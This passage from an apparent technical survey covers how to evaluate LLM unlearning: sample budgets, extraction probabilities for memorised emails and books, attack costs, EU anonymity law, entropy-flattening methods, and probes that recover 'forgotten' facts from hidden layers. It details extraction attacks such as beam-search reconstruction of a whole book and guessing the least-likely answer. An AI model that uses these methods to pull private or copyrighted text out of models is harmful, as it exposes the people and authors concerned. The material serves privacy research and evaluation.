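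The retrained model's 62.2% is therefore a baseline, and comparing NPO's 74.5% with zero instead would make NPO look much worse than it is. Both models must also be measured with the same number of samples. NPO exceeds the retrained model by 3.7 percentage points with one sample and by 12.3 with 128, while the original model exceeds it by 11.9 and 26.4. NPO therefore removed roughly two thirds of the excess at one sample and about half at 128.

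RULE scores far below the baseline, but it may still reveal the true city. A model that rarely names the true city can give it away, just as one that never names it can. Suppose a model names the true city in one reply out of 1,000 and spreads the rest evenly over the other eleven. Its score with 128 samples is 12%, far lower than the ignorant model's. But each wrong city appears about twelve times in those 128 replies, and the true one usually doesn't appear at all. An attacker with a single guess and no way to check it can pick the city that appears least often and be right more than 99% of the time.

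It is not known whether RULE has this weakness on TOFU. Most of TOFU's answers are sentences, not items on a short list, so an attacker can't simply look for the missing one. They could still compare the model's replies with those of a model that never learned the facts, and look for plausible answers that have become unusually rare. A low score on *Leak@k*'s measure doesn't rule out this attack.

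A low score can also come from a broken model. On WMDP's biology questions, the model unlearned with NPO scored 26% at every sample budget, about the same as guessing among four options. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-text replies were gibberish. A developer might accept these failures on hazardous biology questions.

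A score far below the retrained model's can support a claim that users can't obtain the answer, as long as the attacker's best guess also gets worse. But it counts against a claim that no trace remains.

### Counting samples for an exact text

When the secret is the exact wording of a text, the developer can skip the sampling. Hayes and colleagues call a text "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if a model that receives the opening produces the exact continuation at least once in n samples, with probability at least p. Their n is the sample budget, k in the notation used here. If one sample succeeds with probability p_z, then:

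n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

If a model produces a continuation in 1 of every 1,000 samples on average, an attacker needs 693 samples for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once, 2,302 for a 90% chance and 6,905 for 99.9%.

The developer knows the text, so they can run the model over it once, read off the probability of each correct token and multiply these together to get p_z. This works even when p_z is too small to measure by sampling. Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut on 250 passages by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the two methods agreed. The shortcut doesn't carry over directly to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in an order that varies from run to run. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averages p_z over several runs instead.

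It also covers only one wording. A model can reveal a birth city in thousands of sentences, and adding up all their probabilities is impractical, so for facts developers still need to sample replies and judge them.

Hayes and colleagues applied their measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data of the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while sampling with a very large budget extracted 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also overestimate what an attacker with a small budget would extract. An attacker who requires at least a 50% chance of extracting each email needs more than 17 samples per email to match greedy decoding on the smaller model.

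The budget again affected the ranking. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under random sampling, regardless of the number of samples.

With budgets this large, a model might produce the text by chance. To check how often this happens, Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails that the model had never seen. After 500,000 queries and with a required success rate of 90%, 0.3% of the unseen emails counted as extractable, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The rate for unseen emails is close to zero because 50 tokens in a row are much harder to guess than a fact such as a birth city. A large sample budget therefore needs little correction for guessing only when the target is a long exact text.

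### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used the same calculation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* to measure how much of particular books a model has memorised. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each step gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. They didn't test unlearning in any of the 14 models, but a developer could use the same procedure unchanged to check whether a model has forgotten a book.

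The threshold is conservative. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training ended, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability above one in a quadrillion.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but the share differs enormously between books. The table shows how much of each of two books lies in passages whose probability of extraction exceeds each of three thresholds. It also gives the number of samples needed at each threshold for an even chance of extracting a passage.

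| Book | 50% or more (1 sample) | 10% or more (7 samples) | 1% or more (69 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta, which makes the Llama models. The sample budget hardly affects the exposed share of his book, but the exposed share of *Harry Potter* more than doubles when the budget rises from one sample to 69.

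Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody would steal a book this way. The attacker would need half the text to supply the openings, might need 1,000 tries for each missing passage, and couldn't tell which try was right. In the terms used here, the attacker has a large k but can't recognise the secret, so the measurement shows what is in the model rather than what a pirate would get out of it.

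Cooper and colleagues also found an attack on the same model that takes only one attempt, because it involves no chance. They gave the model the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations in play and settles on the most probable. They then fed the output back in as the next prompt, with a small fix at the chapter breaks, and got a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. They add that beam search may also recover, on the first try, some passages that sampling would produce once in 1,000 times. A claim that rests on a sample budget should therefore include the assumption that the attacker is limited to sampling, which doesn't hold for anyone who has the weights.

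### What a budget costs

Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values for n and p, since people will tolerate more risk for a stock phrase than for a phone number. They suggest setting n above the number of queries an attacker could realistically make, and perhaps limiting each user's requests to enforce this.

Token prices give a rough estimate of what the attacker can afford. They vary a lot between models, but at an illustrative $10 per million tokens for both prompts and replies, a request with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token reply costs a tenth of a cent.

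| How often the model emits the text | Samples for even odds | Cost at $10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | $0.69 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | $69 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | $6,900 |

Even at ten times the price, the first row would cost a few dollars at most. The 128 samples used on TOFU cost about 13 cents for replies of this length. Papers on attacks have begun to report budgets in money as well. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) lists, for each book and each commercial model, how many times the researchers asked the model to continue and what this cost in dollars.

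The cost of queries is thus a weak defence for any secret that appears more often than about once in 100,000 replies. Limits on requests help more, but an attacker can get around them by opening several accounts. Often the main constraint is checking whether a candidate secret is real, since testing a phone number, for instance, means calling it.

If a developer can defend the twelve-city claim against an attacker with enough samples to effectively know the model's output probabilities, the developer doesn't have to predict what a sample will cost next year.

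### Means reasonably likely to be used

European data protection law has a similar notion of an attacker's budget. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside the General Data Protection Regulation. For "any data subject", the likelihood that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains such data through queries, "intentionally or not". The assessment of both likelihoods must take account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or another person.

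The phrase "any data subject" points to the most exposed person, so an average over the forget set is not enough. The opinion explicitly includes probabilistic extraction, so a model can fail even if its most likely reply is harmless. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model and the possibility that it reaches unintended people. A test limited to sampled replies would not cover these cases.

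The phrase "intentionally or not" widens the sample budget beyond any single attacker. Cooper and colleagues, writing about copyright, note that a million users might independently enter the same opening words. If the model completes them with a private text once in 1,000 times, about 1,000 people will see it without attempting an attack. Cooper and colleagues argue that in copyright law, the effort needed to produce the text matters for deciding who is responsible. The case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts produce the text than when a user has run thousands of prompts to get one copy.

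The EDPB lists objective factors for judging what is "insignificant", rather than setting a probability or a number of guesses or samples. The factors include the available technology, the context in which the developer releases the model, and the cost and time of obtaining further information that would identify someone. The last factor is close to the money and time needed to check a guess. On these criteria, it would be hard to call a leak insignificant if anyone could produce it for 69 cents and confirm it with a phone call. A leak that costs the same to produce but appears among 999 equally plausible inventions is a harder case.

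For the general meaning of anonymity, the 2024 opinion relies on a 2014 opinion, under which anonymity depends on whether anyone could single out a person, link their records or infer information about them. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft replacement, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and took comments until 30 October. The draft follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice and makes anonymity relative, as the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on "the means each is reasonably likely to use" (Chatzitheodorou, *It's all 'relative'*, 2026).

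If the final version keeps this approach and regulators apply it to models, they will need separate pairs of budgets for a customer who can only sample replies, a company that has downloaded the weights, and a developer who still has the original model. The same unlearned model could then pass under the customer's budgets but fail under the developer's.

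## Whether flattening the output distribution is enough

Flattening trains a model to spread its output probability evenly on forget-set questions, so that its answers carry no information. An attacker's sampling budget would then matter less, because even a thousand replies drawn from a perfectly even distribution would all be random.

Flattening the output distribution limits what a sampled token can leak. The limit doesn't hold for an attacker who reads the probabilities, and it can fail for a whole reply even when the distribution looks flat at every token in the training data.

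### How the methods flatten

The entropy maximisation loss from Yuan and colleagues compares the model's next-token distribution P with the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the K tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/K. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖U) = Σ p log (p × K) = log K − H(P)

Minimising this divergence is therefore the same as maximising the entropy H(P). The loss is zero when P is uniform and cannot exceed log K, which is 14.97 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Gradient ascent has no such limit and can damage the model indefinitely. Yuan and colleagues average the loss over every token of the question and the answer, and add ordinary training on the retained data.

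The method scored 0.95 for forget efficacy and 0.74 for utility on other questions when used to remove 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU. NPO with the same retained-data training scored 0.77 and 0.56. When the method was used to remove knowledge of 20 real people from Llama 3, accuracy on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell only from 51.1% to 48.5%, whereas both versions of NPO reduced it to zero.

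Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, work on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Their loss penalises gaps between the logits. They flatten as far as they can while keeping the loss on retained data below a limit ε, which they set slightly above the original model's loss. The training objective is:

forget loss + λ × (retain loss − ε)

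After a warm-up with λ fixed, the algorithm adjusts λ at every step, raising it when the retain loss exceeds ε and lowering it, to zero if necessary, when the loss is below ε. The developer therefore chooses how much damage to accept instead of tuning a weight by trial and error.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, flatten much less of the output. They use a language model to mark the sensitive words in each answer. Training then pulls the logits of the K most likely candidates towards a common value at the first few tokens of each marked span. Later sensitive tokens receive no training signal of their own, and a penalty keeps predictions for ordinary words close to the original model's.

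Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, flatten the output distribution only at the tokens that express the fact, such as "Carrie" in an answer about Stephen King's first novel. They combine this with reinforcement learning that rewards refusals. They justify flattening by showing that the original model's entropy at such tokens was much higher for invented facts it had never seen than for facts it had memorised. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, the overlap between the model's replies and the true answers fell from 76.9% to 22.6%. In one series of tests, adding the flattening term reduced this overlap from 25.6% to 22.1%, and from 36.2% to 31.5% under adversarial prompts.

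Zhai and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B after removing 5% of TOFU. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a value near zero means the test easily distinguishes the two. The truth ratio score is higher when the model treats true and false answers more alike.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Truth ratio on forgotten authors |
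|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Below 0.0001 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Entesari and colleagues | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Zhai and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Zhai and colleagues count a higher truth ratio as better, but both flattening methods raised it above the retrained model's value. The method from Entesari and colleagues exceeded that value by more, and the resulting model was easy to distinguish from the retrained one. The method did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, though, with a forget quality of 0.52.

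These rankings are not very stable. Entesari and colleagues report that their method matches or beats its rivals. Zhai and colleagues rank their own method above NPO at forgetting, but Xu, Qu and colleagues found the reverse on RWKU, where the overlap was 38.0% after Zhai and colleagues' method and 31.5% after NPO. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. None of these scores measures an attacker's success rate, which is a more important limitation for a claim of forgetting.

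### The opposite approach

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) lower the output entropy on forget-set questions in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They did this to address leaks that greedy decoding misses, such as those they found by repeatedly sampling a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

Their method adds two terms to an existing unlearning loss such as NPO. One lowers the entropy of each next token on the forget set, and a smaller one raises it on retained data so that other replies stay varied. They can then make a reply fully deterministic by setting the temperature to zero when the model's average confidence in it passes a threshold.

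On TOFU, the word overlap between greedy replies and the true answers was similar for the two methods, at 0.20 with this method and 0.22 with NPO alone. They differed under sampling, where the variation in leakage between replies approached zero as Scholten and colleagues increased the weight on the entropy term. If the model always gives the same harmless reply, an attacker learns no more from 128 samples than from one.

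### Why both approaches can succeed

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can calculate it from the entropy of the sampled reply, Y, instead of the entropy of the secret, X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the model's output for a given secret, averaged over secrets. H(Y) is the entropy of the output pooled over all secrets. Leakage is H(Y) − H(Y|X), and there are two ways to make it zero.

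Flattening raises H(Y|X). If Y is a single token, H(Y) can't exceed log K, so:

I(X;Y) ≤ log K − H(Y|X)

The right-hand side is the average of the maximum-entropy loss. If that average covers the possible values of the secret, a low loss therefore guarantees that one sampled token leaks little about the secret, whatever the prior.

Sharpening lowers H(Y|X), which on its own would increase leakage. It reduces leakage only if H(Y) falls as well, meaning that the model gives the same reply whatever the secret is, such as "I don't know" for everyone. Suppose instead that the model always answers "Oslo" for people born in Lisbon, "Cairo" for people born in Oslo, and so on, with a different wrong city for each true one. Every reply is wrong and the output entropy is zero, but an attacker who knows the pattern gets all 3.58 bits from one reply. If training picked a wrong city at random for each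 person, the reply would only rule out one city and leak 0.13 bits.

A partial version of this pattern is plausible in practice. Zhai and colleagues point out that when training only suppresses an answer, its probability may move to a closely related answer. For example, if a model's answer changes from Lisbon to Porto, the new answer is still a strong hint to the original.

Both routes lead to the condition for zero leakage that Alvim and colleagues cite, which is independence:

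p(y|x) = p(y) for every secret x and observation y

By Bayes' rule, the posterior then equals the prior after every observation. Shannon entropy, min-entropy and guessing entropy are all unchanged, because each depends only on the attacker's probabilities. Conversely, zero leakage implies that the posterior equals the prior only when leakage is measured by mutual information. For example, the model that hesitates about people who are ill leaves both min-entropy and guessing entropy unchanged, even though its hesitation changes the attacker's probabilities.

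A model's output can have low entropy and still be independent of a person's birth city. A model that names Paris 90% of the time for every person, and each other city about 0.9% of the time, has an output entropy of only 0.81 bits, 23% of the maximum, but leaks nothing about anyone's birth city. A model that never learned the birth cities may well guess this way, since some cities are more common in text than others.

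A developer could test independence directly with invented facts. They would train twelve copies of the model, moving each forgotten person's birth city one place along the list each time so that the person has a different city in every copy. They would then unlearn the same 48 people from all the copies and compare the replies. If the replies about a person vary no more between cities than between repeated runs with the same city, the test has found no leak.

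### Twelve cities at 97% of maximum entropy

Suppose a flattened model gives the true city a probability of 0.1% and each of the other eleven cities 9.08%. The output entropy is 3.47 bits, or 97% of the maximum. One sampled reply leaks 0.12 bits, whether measured by mutual information or min-entropy, and the expected number of guesses falls only from 6.5 to 6.01. This is a good result against an attacker who gets a single reply.

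An attacker who can see the probabilities picks the lowest and is right every time.

This failure barely raises the maximum-entropy loss. Each answer contributes −p log p to the entropy, and this term approaches zero as p does. Even if the model never named the true city, the loss would be only 0.13 bits. If it instead spread its probability evenly over a full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, leaving out only the true one, the loss would be less than 0.00005 bits.

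Other versions of the loss are more sensitive. Entesari and colleagues swap the two distributions in the entropy-maximising loss, which gives −(1/K) Σ log p. This grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. For the 97% model, it is 0.42 bits above its minimum instead of 0.12. Penalties on the logits are also more sensitive, since a city 91 times less likely than the others has a logit 4.5 lower.

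Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that their method avoided the worst form of this problem on TOFU. Their forget efficacy is one minus the average of five scores. One of these, based on the truth ratio, rises when the model prefers either the true answer or the false ones. If the true answer were 91 times less likely than the false ones, this score alone would keep forget efficacy below about 0.8. Their method reached 0.95, which is possible only if true and false answers had fairly similar probabilities on average. Some questions could still have a large gap between the two.

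A flatter output might not stop an attacker who can read the probabilities. If the true city has a probability of 8.30% and each other city 8.34%, the entropy is more than 99.9999% of the maximum, and a million sampled replies would leak at most about one bit in total. But if the method always makes the true city slightly less likely than the rest, an attacker who sees the exact probabilities can still identify it immediately. Rounding the published probabilities to the nearest percentage point would remove this clue, but it wouldn't have helped with the 97% model.

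Flattening only the top candidates can create another clue. Suppose the original model's four most likely cities included the true one, and training gave those four equal logits but left the other eight uneven. An attacker who spots the group has a 25% chance of guessing the true city in one try, three times the baseline of 1 in 12. This leaks 1.58 bits, even though the output is perfectly even within the group. Zhai and colleagues can choose a common value low enough to push the whole group down, which would make the true answer rarer in samples, but the group might still stand out.

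### When only the first token is flat

Suppose that flattening leaves ten equally likely candidates for the first token of a forgotten paragraph, one of them correct, and that the model remains almost certain of every later token. Each sample then reproduces the paragraph about one time in ten. The chance that at least one of 22 samples contains it is:

1 − 0.9^22 = 90%

When the model is sampled once, the flattening adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of protection, whether the paragraph has twenty tokens or two hundred. To hide the paragraph properly, the model would have to spread probability evenly over complete alternative texts, as in decoy methods.

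An attacker who can write the start of the model's reply needs at most ten tries, one for each candidate. They may not need an outside source to recognise the right one, because a model is often unusually confident when it continues text it has memorised.

The method from Zhai and colleagues resembles this example, since it leaves later sensitive tokens alone on the theory that disrupting the first few is enough. But the example is more extreme than what they found. They measured exact memorisation, the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first given the correct preceding text. On Llama-2-7B, their method lowered this from 99.9% to 59.4%, and the retrained model scored 66.7%. Training on the first tokens must therefore have disturbed the later ones too. A developer shouldn't count on this effect without testing for it, and the test should calculate the probability of the whole passage.

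The loss from Yuan and colleagues covers every token, but training measures the entropy of each next token only after the true preceding words. The limit on leakage for a whole reply would require the same flatness after whatever words the model itself had generated, and most of those openings never appear in training. A model's output distribution could be flat at every token of the recorded answer, yet the model could still reveal the fact after an opening that the developer didn't think of.

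### A rank test on a trained model

Chen and colleagues tested the question raised by the twelve-city example, which is where the true answer ranks after real unlearning. Their own method lowers the probability of the answer and separately trains the model to refuse. In a multiple-choice test without refusals, they recorded how highly the unlearned model ranked the true answer among four options.

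| Rank of the true answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 (most likely) | 15.8% |
| 2 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 30.0% |
| 4 (least likely) | 24.2% |

The entropy of these shares is 97.9% of the maximum. This is more useful than knowing that output entropy is 97.9% of its maximum, because it describes where the correct answer falls in the ranking, which is what an attacker who sees the ranking wants to know. Choosing the answer ranked least likely is correct 24.2% of the time, about the same as blind guessing.

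The shares can serve as a rough posterior for an attacker who sees the ranking and treats all questions alike.

| Measure | Blind guess | After seeing the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 2 bits | 1.96 bits |
| Min-entropy | 2 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Guessing entropy | 2.5 guesses | 2.26 guesses |

The 30% success rate of the best fixed rule gives a min-entropy leakage of log₂(0.30/0.25), or 0.26 bits. Mutual information is only 0.04 bits. Before unlearning, the model answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, which gives a min-entropy leakage of 1.30 bits.

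Even the 0.26 bits may be noise. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 120 questions, and Chen and colleagues calculated that the best of four useless rules would do at least this well 47% of the time. But a sample this small can't rule out a true success rate of about 38% for the best rule, which would be 0.6 bits. Chen and colleagues also tried discarding the top choice and guessing among the other three, which succeeds 28.1% of the time.

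There is also evidence of a leak outside these questions. The benchmark's separate test set checks whether forgetting carries over to questions the developer did not train on. The same unlearned model answered 40% of those correctly, down from 60.8% before unlearning but well above the 25% expected by chance. Taking the model's answer as a guess therefore gives a min-entropy leakage of 0.68 bits. A smaller unlearned model from the same family answered only 7.5% correctly, which is so far below chance that the developer should check whether someone could identify the correct answers because the model avoids them. Refusals might also explain some of the low score, since the no-refusal rule applied only to the rank test.

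The rank test takes little compute, and any developer who flattens outputs can run it, but it covers only rules based on rank. An attacker might also use the size of the gaps between the options' probabilities, or compare the probabilities with those of a model that never learned the facts.

### When flatness marks what was deleted

So far the secret has been the answer to a question, but it can also be which items the developer deleted. Flattening can reveal this, just as selective refusals can. Suppose the output distribution of Kaleem's model is perfectly flat for the 48 forgotten people and confident for the other 60 it learned. An attacker learns nothing about the 48 birth cities but can tell exactly who was removed. The attacker's success rate at guessing whether a given person was removed rises from 55.6% to 100%, which is a min-entropy leakage of 0.85 bits and a mutual information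 of 0.99 bits per person.

Sharpening has the same weakness. Scholten and colleagues report that the model's confidence rose considerably on the forget set but stayed about the same on retained data. If the temperature drops to zero only for questions about the forget set, an attacker can ask each question ten times and note which ones get identical replies.

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered these problems earlier. One older method trains a model to imitate a randomly initialised "bad teacher" on the forgotten images, much as Yuan and colleagues aim for the behaviour of untrained weights. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) found that methods of this kind lowered accuracy on forgotten images to the level of a model retrained without them and then kept lowering it, so the result depended on when training stopped. A retrained classifier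 can still recognise most cat pictures it has never seen, so complete confusion about a few particular cat pictures looks suspicious.

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, therefore raise uncertainty only to the level that the original model shows on unseen images. They call the danger of going further the Streisand effect, where an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Their method trains a copy of the classifier to imitate the original model's probabilities after adjusting them with a temperature:

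temperature = exp (α × (accuracy on forgotten images − accuracy on unseen images))

With α = 2, the paper's value, the temperature is 1.35 when the copy's accuracy is 95% and the original model's is 80%. This flattens the probabilities. If the copy's accuracy drops to 70%, the temperature becomes 0.82 and training sharpens them again. Temperature alone would leave the top choice the same, so random noise in the original model's scores helps change some of the copy's answers.

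Spartalis and colleagues compared the unlearned classifier with a retrained one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each model's output distribution is from the average of the two. Zero means the outputs are identical. After they made one of their classifiers forget 10% of the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the divergence was 1.67 × 10⁻⁴. Assigning random labels to the forgotten images, which raises entropy without a limit, gave 5.84 × 10⁻⁴.

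This is good evidence for limiting the flattening, but the theory behind the limit is looser than it appears. Spartalis and colleagues start from a condition on entropy, then cite Fano's inequality to replace it with the condition that the two accuracies match. The inequality only gives a bound, so equal accuracies don't imply equal entropies. Individual images can also still stand out when the averages match.

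The same idea could apply to language models. Xu, Qu and colleagues could use the original model's entropy on invented facts as a natural upper limit, but their loss keeps rewarding higher entropy beyond that point. Entesari and colleagues likewise warn that pushing beyond what retraining would achieve may make it easier to train the forgotten knowledge back into the model.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* describes an attack that uses high entropy to identify which classes an image classifier has forgotten, such as every picture of a particular digit. For each class, the attacker searches for an artificial image that the model assigns to that class as confidently as possible. The search works less well for a forgotten class, so the model's probabilities for the resulting image stay more spread out. The attacker then splits the classes into two groups and labels the group with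 the higher average entropy as forgotten.

When the model had forgotten one class out of ten, the attack correctly labelled 98.5% of classes as forgotten or kept with access to the weights, and about 77% with queries alone. Labelling every class as kept would be right 90% of the time, which is a higher baseline than the 50% for random guessing that the study uses. Against the 90% baseline, the attack with the weights is clearly informative, but the result for queries alone doesn't establish a leak.

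Given access to the weights, the attack labelled every class correctly, even when the developer had retrained the model. High entropy can therefore be a normal result of never having seen a class, so a claim that no trace of the data remains would have to include that entropy in its baseline. A claim that nobody can tell what was deleted would fail even with perfect retraining.

### Three attackers

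How much protection a flat output gives depends on how the attacker uses it and what else they can access. One attacker adopts the model's probabilities as their own. Another uses knowledge of how the unlearning method behaves to interpret those probabilities. A third has the weights, and so can also use any information left in the hidden layers.

The table applies this to the 97% model and to a model that gives every city the same probability, whichever is the true one. Each figure is the uncertainty left after the attacker has read the probabilities, and mutual information is the fall in Shannon entropy from 3.58 bits. The figures for an attacker who trusts the 97% model describe only what that attacker believes. If the attacker tried the cities in order from the model's most likely to its least likely, the true one would be the twelfth guess. The ranges in the last column are the widest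 possible because an even output doesn't limit what an attacker could learn from the weights.

| Model and measure | Trusts the output | Knows the method | Has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% model: Shannon entropy | 3.47 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 97% model: min-entropy | 3.46 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 97% model: guessing entropy | 6.01 guesses | 1 guess | 1 guess |
| Perfectly even: Shannon entropy | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits | 0 to 3.58 bits |
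| Perfectly even: min-entropy | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits | 0 to 3.58 bits |
| Perfectly even: guessing entropy | 6.5 guesses | 6.5 guesses | 1 to 6.5 guesses |

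## Measuring what remains inside the model

Even when a model's output gives every candidate city the same probability, an attacker with the weights may be able to recover anywhere from none to all of the 3.58 bits of information about a forgotten birth city. A developer has to examine the hidden layers to narrow that range.

The range follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing an observation can't add information about a secret. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and the output layer turns the last hidden state into probabilities. The attacker already knows the prompt, so anything the output reveals about a person's city must have come through the hidden state, and before that from the weights. With S for the secret:

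I(S; output) ≤ I(S; hidden state) ≤ I(S; weights)

Min-entropy leakage is also never higher at the output than in the hidden state. The hidden state can contain any amount of the information even when the output leaks none, so output tests can find a leak but can't rule one out in a model whose weights the developer releases.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small open models, then faked forgetting by subtracting 10 from the raw scores of the answers to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, this passed all their tests that only run the model. An attacker who can see the hidden states can ignore the subtraction.

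### A direction that the output layer ignores

A theorem in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026) describes how a model could hide information in this way without an obvious patch. The output layer multiplies the hidden state R by a matrix W and adds a constant to give each possible token a raw score. The token probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so they don't change if moving the hidden state in some direction v raises every score by the same amount. A direction is "ε-insensitive" if moving one unit along it changes all the scores by the same amount, to within ε.

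Suppose now that the hidden state's position along v depends on the secret. Its average position is μ for a given secret, and bell-shaped noise with standard deviation τ blurs it. Then, in nats:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log (1 + N(μ) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Z is the next token, C is the context (the prompt and the text so far), and N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals the variance if μ is a normal distribution. The theorem also assumes the noise is independent of the context and the secret.

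The lower bound on the information in the hidden state depends on the layers below the output layer. The upper bound on what the token reveals shrinks with ε, which depends only on the output layer, so training can reduce ε to zero without changing the information in the hidden state. If μ has a variance of 1, τ is 0.25 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 2.04 bits about the secret, but the token reveals at most 0.00014 bits.

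The lower bound isn't useful for birth cities. Entropy power is zero for a secret with a finite list of values, so the bound only guarantees that the information isn't negative. Leakage still depends on how far apart the cities are relative to the noise. If the twelve cities sat one unit apart along v, with noise of 0.1, an observer could almost always identify the city from the hidden state.

A more serious weakness is that the two bounds measure different things, since the first averages over contexts and the second holds the context fixed. In the theorem's set-up, the context fully determines the hidden state, so once the context is known, neither the hidden state nor the token can add any information about S. A real attacker knows the prompt but is unsure what the model learned. Twelve copies of a model, each taught a different city for the same person, would represent that uncertainty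 better, and their hidden states could differ along v while their outputs agreed.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. For each layer of an unlearned model, the researchers trained a new output layer, or probe, to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden state. They trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. The correct answer to one MUSE question, about the year of a party, was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe a few layers below the output produced 2005. On MUSE's news articles, the unlearned model's outputs reproduced almost none of the original wording, but probes on several layers still recovered a significant amount of it.

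These probes generate text, which mattered for RMU. RMU had reduced multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 31.2%, lower than two rival methods had, and earlier tests with simpler probes had found little left. The generating probes recovered substantially more after RMU than after the rivals. The study compared unlearned models with the original, not with a retrained model, so some of what the probes recovered may be possible to work out from the retained data.

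The researchers also trained a model to defeat such probes. On the news articles, a short round of fine-tuning on part of the forget set raised its word-for-word recall score from 0.9 to 26.8, compared with 41.5 for the NPO model. On TOFU, both methods scored 20.4 after fine-tuning. Blocking one kind of probe therefore protects unevenly against an attacker who can change the weights.

### The Information Difference Index

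An earlier attempt to put a number on hidden information came from research on image classifiers. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, took as their secret a label Y that is 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. They estimated the mutual information between this label and the features at each layer, then compared the unlearned model with both the original and a retrained one:

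IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

The sums in the Information Difference Index (IDI) run over the layers. The index is 0 if the unlearned model's features contain as much information about the label as a retrained model's, and 1 if they contain as much as the original model's. A negative value means they contain less than the retrained model's, which is the hidden-layer counterpart of over-suppression.

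To estimate each term, Jeon and colleagues froze the model up to the chosen layer and trained a fresh copy of the remaining layers to match features with labels. The resulting score, InfoNCE, is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact only if the trained network is as good as possible.

One of the six methods compared was a deliberate cheat that retrained only the classifier's last layer to imitate the original model with the forgotten class removed. This took 6.2 seconds. The method did best on a membership test and second best on similarity to a retrained model's outputs, but all the earlier layers were unchanged, so its index is 1.

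The table gives the index for four published methods, each tested on forgetting one class of the small CIFAR-10 image dataset and five classes of the much larger ImageNet. COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad teacher | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The bad teacher method is the closest of these to entropy maximisation, and by this measure it removed nothing from the hidden layers. Jeon and colleagues tested the practical effect by attaching new final layers to the CIFAR-10 models and training them on 2% of the data. Accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 82% for the bad teacher method and SalUn, but reached no more than 41% for the retrained model.

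An index result doesn't carry over to new data. SCRUB looks almost perfect on one dataset but keeps half the information on the other. The index also adds up signed differences across layers, so a surplus in one layer can cancel a deficit in another. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how many bits are left.

### Unlearned and residual knowledge

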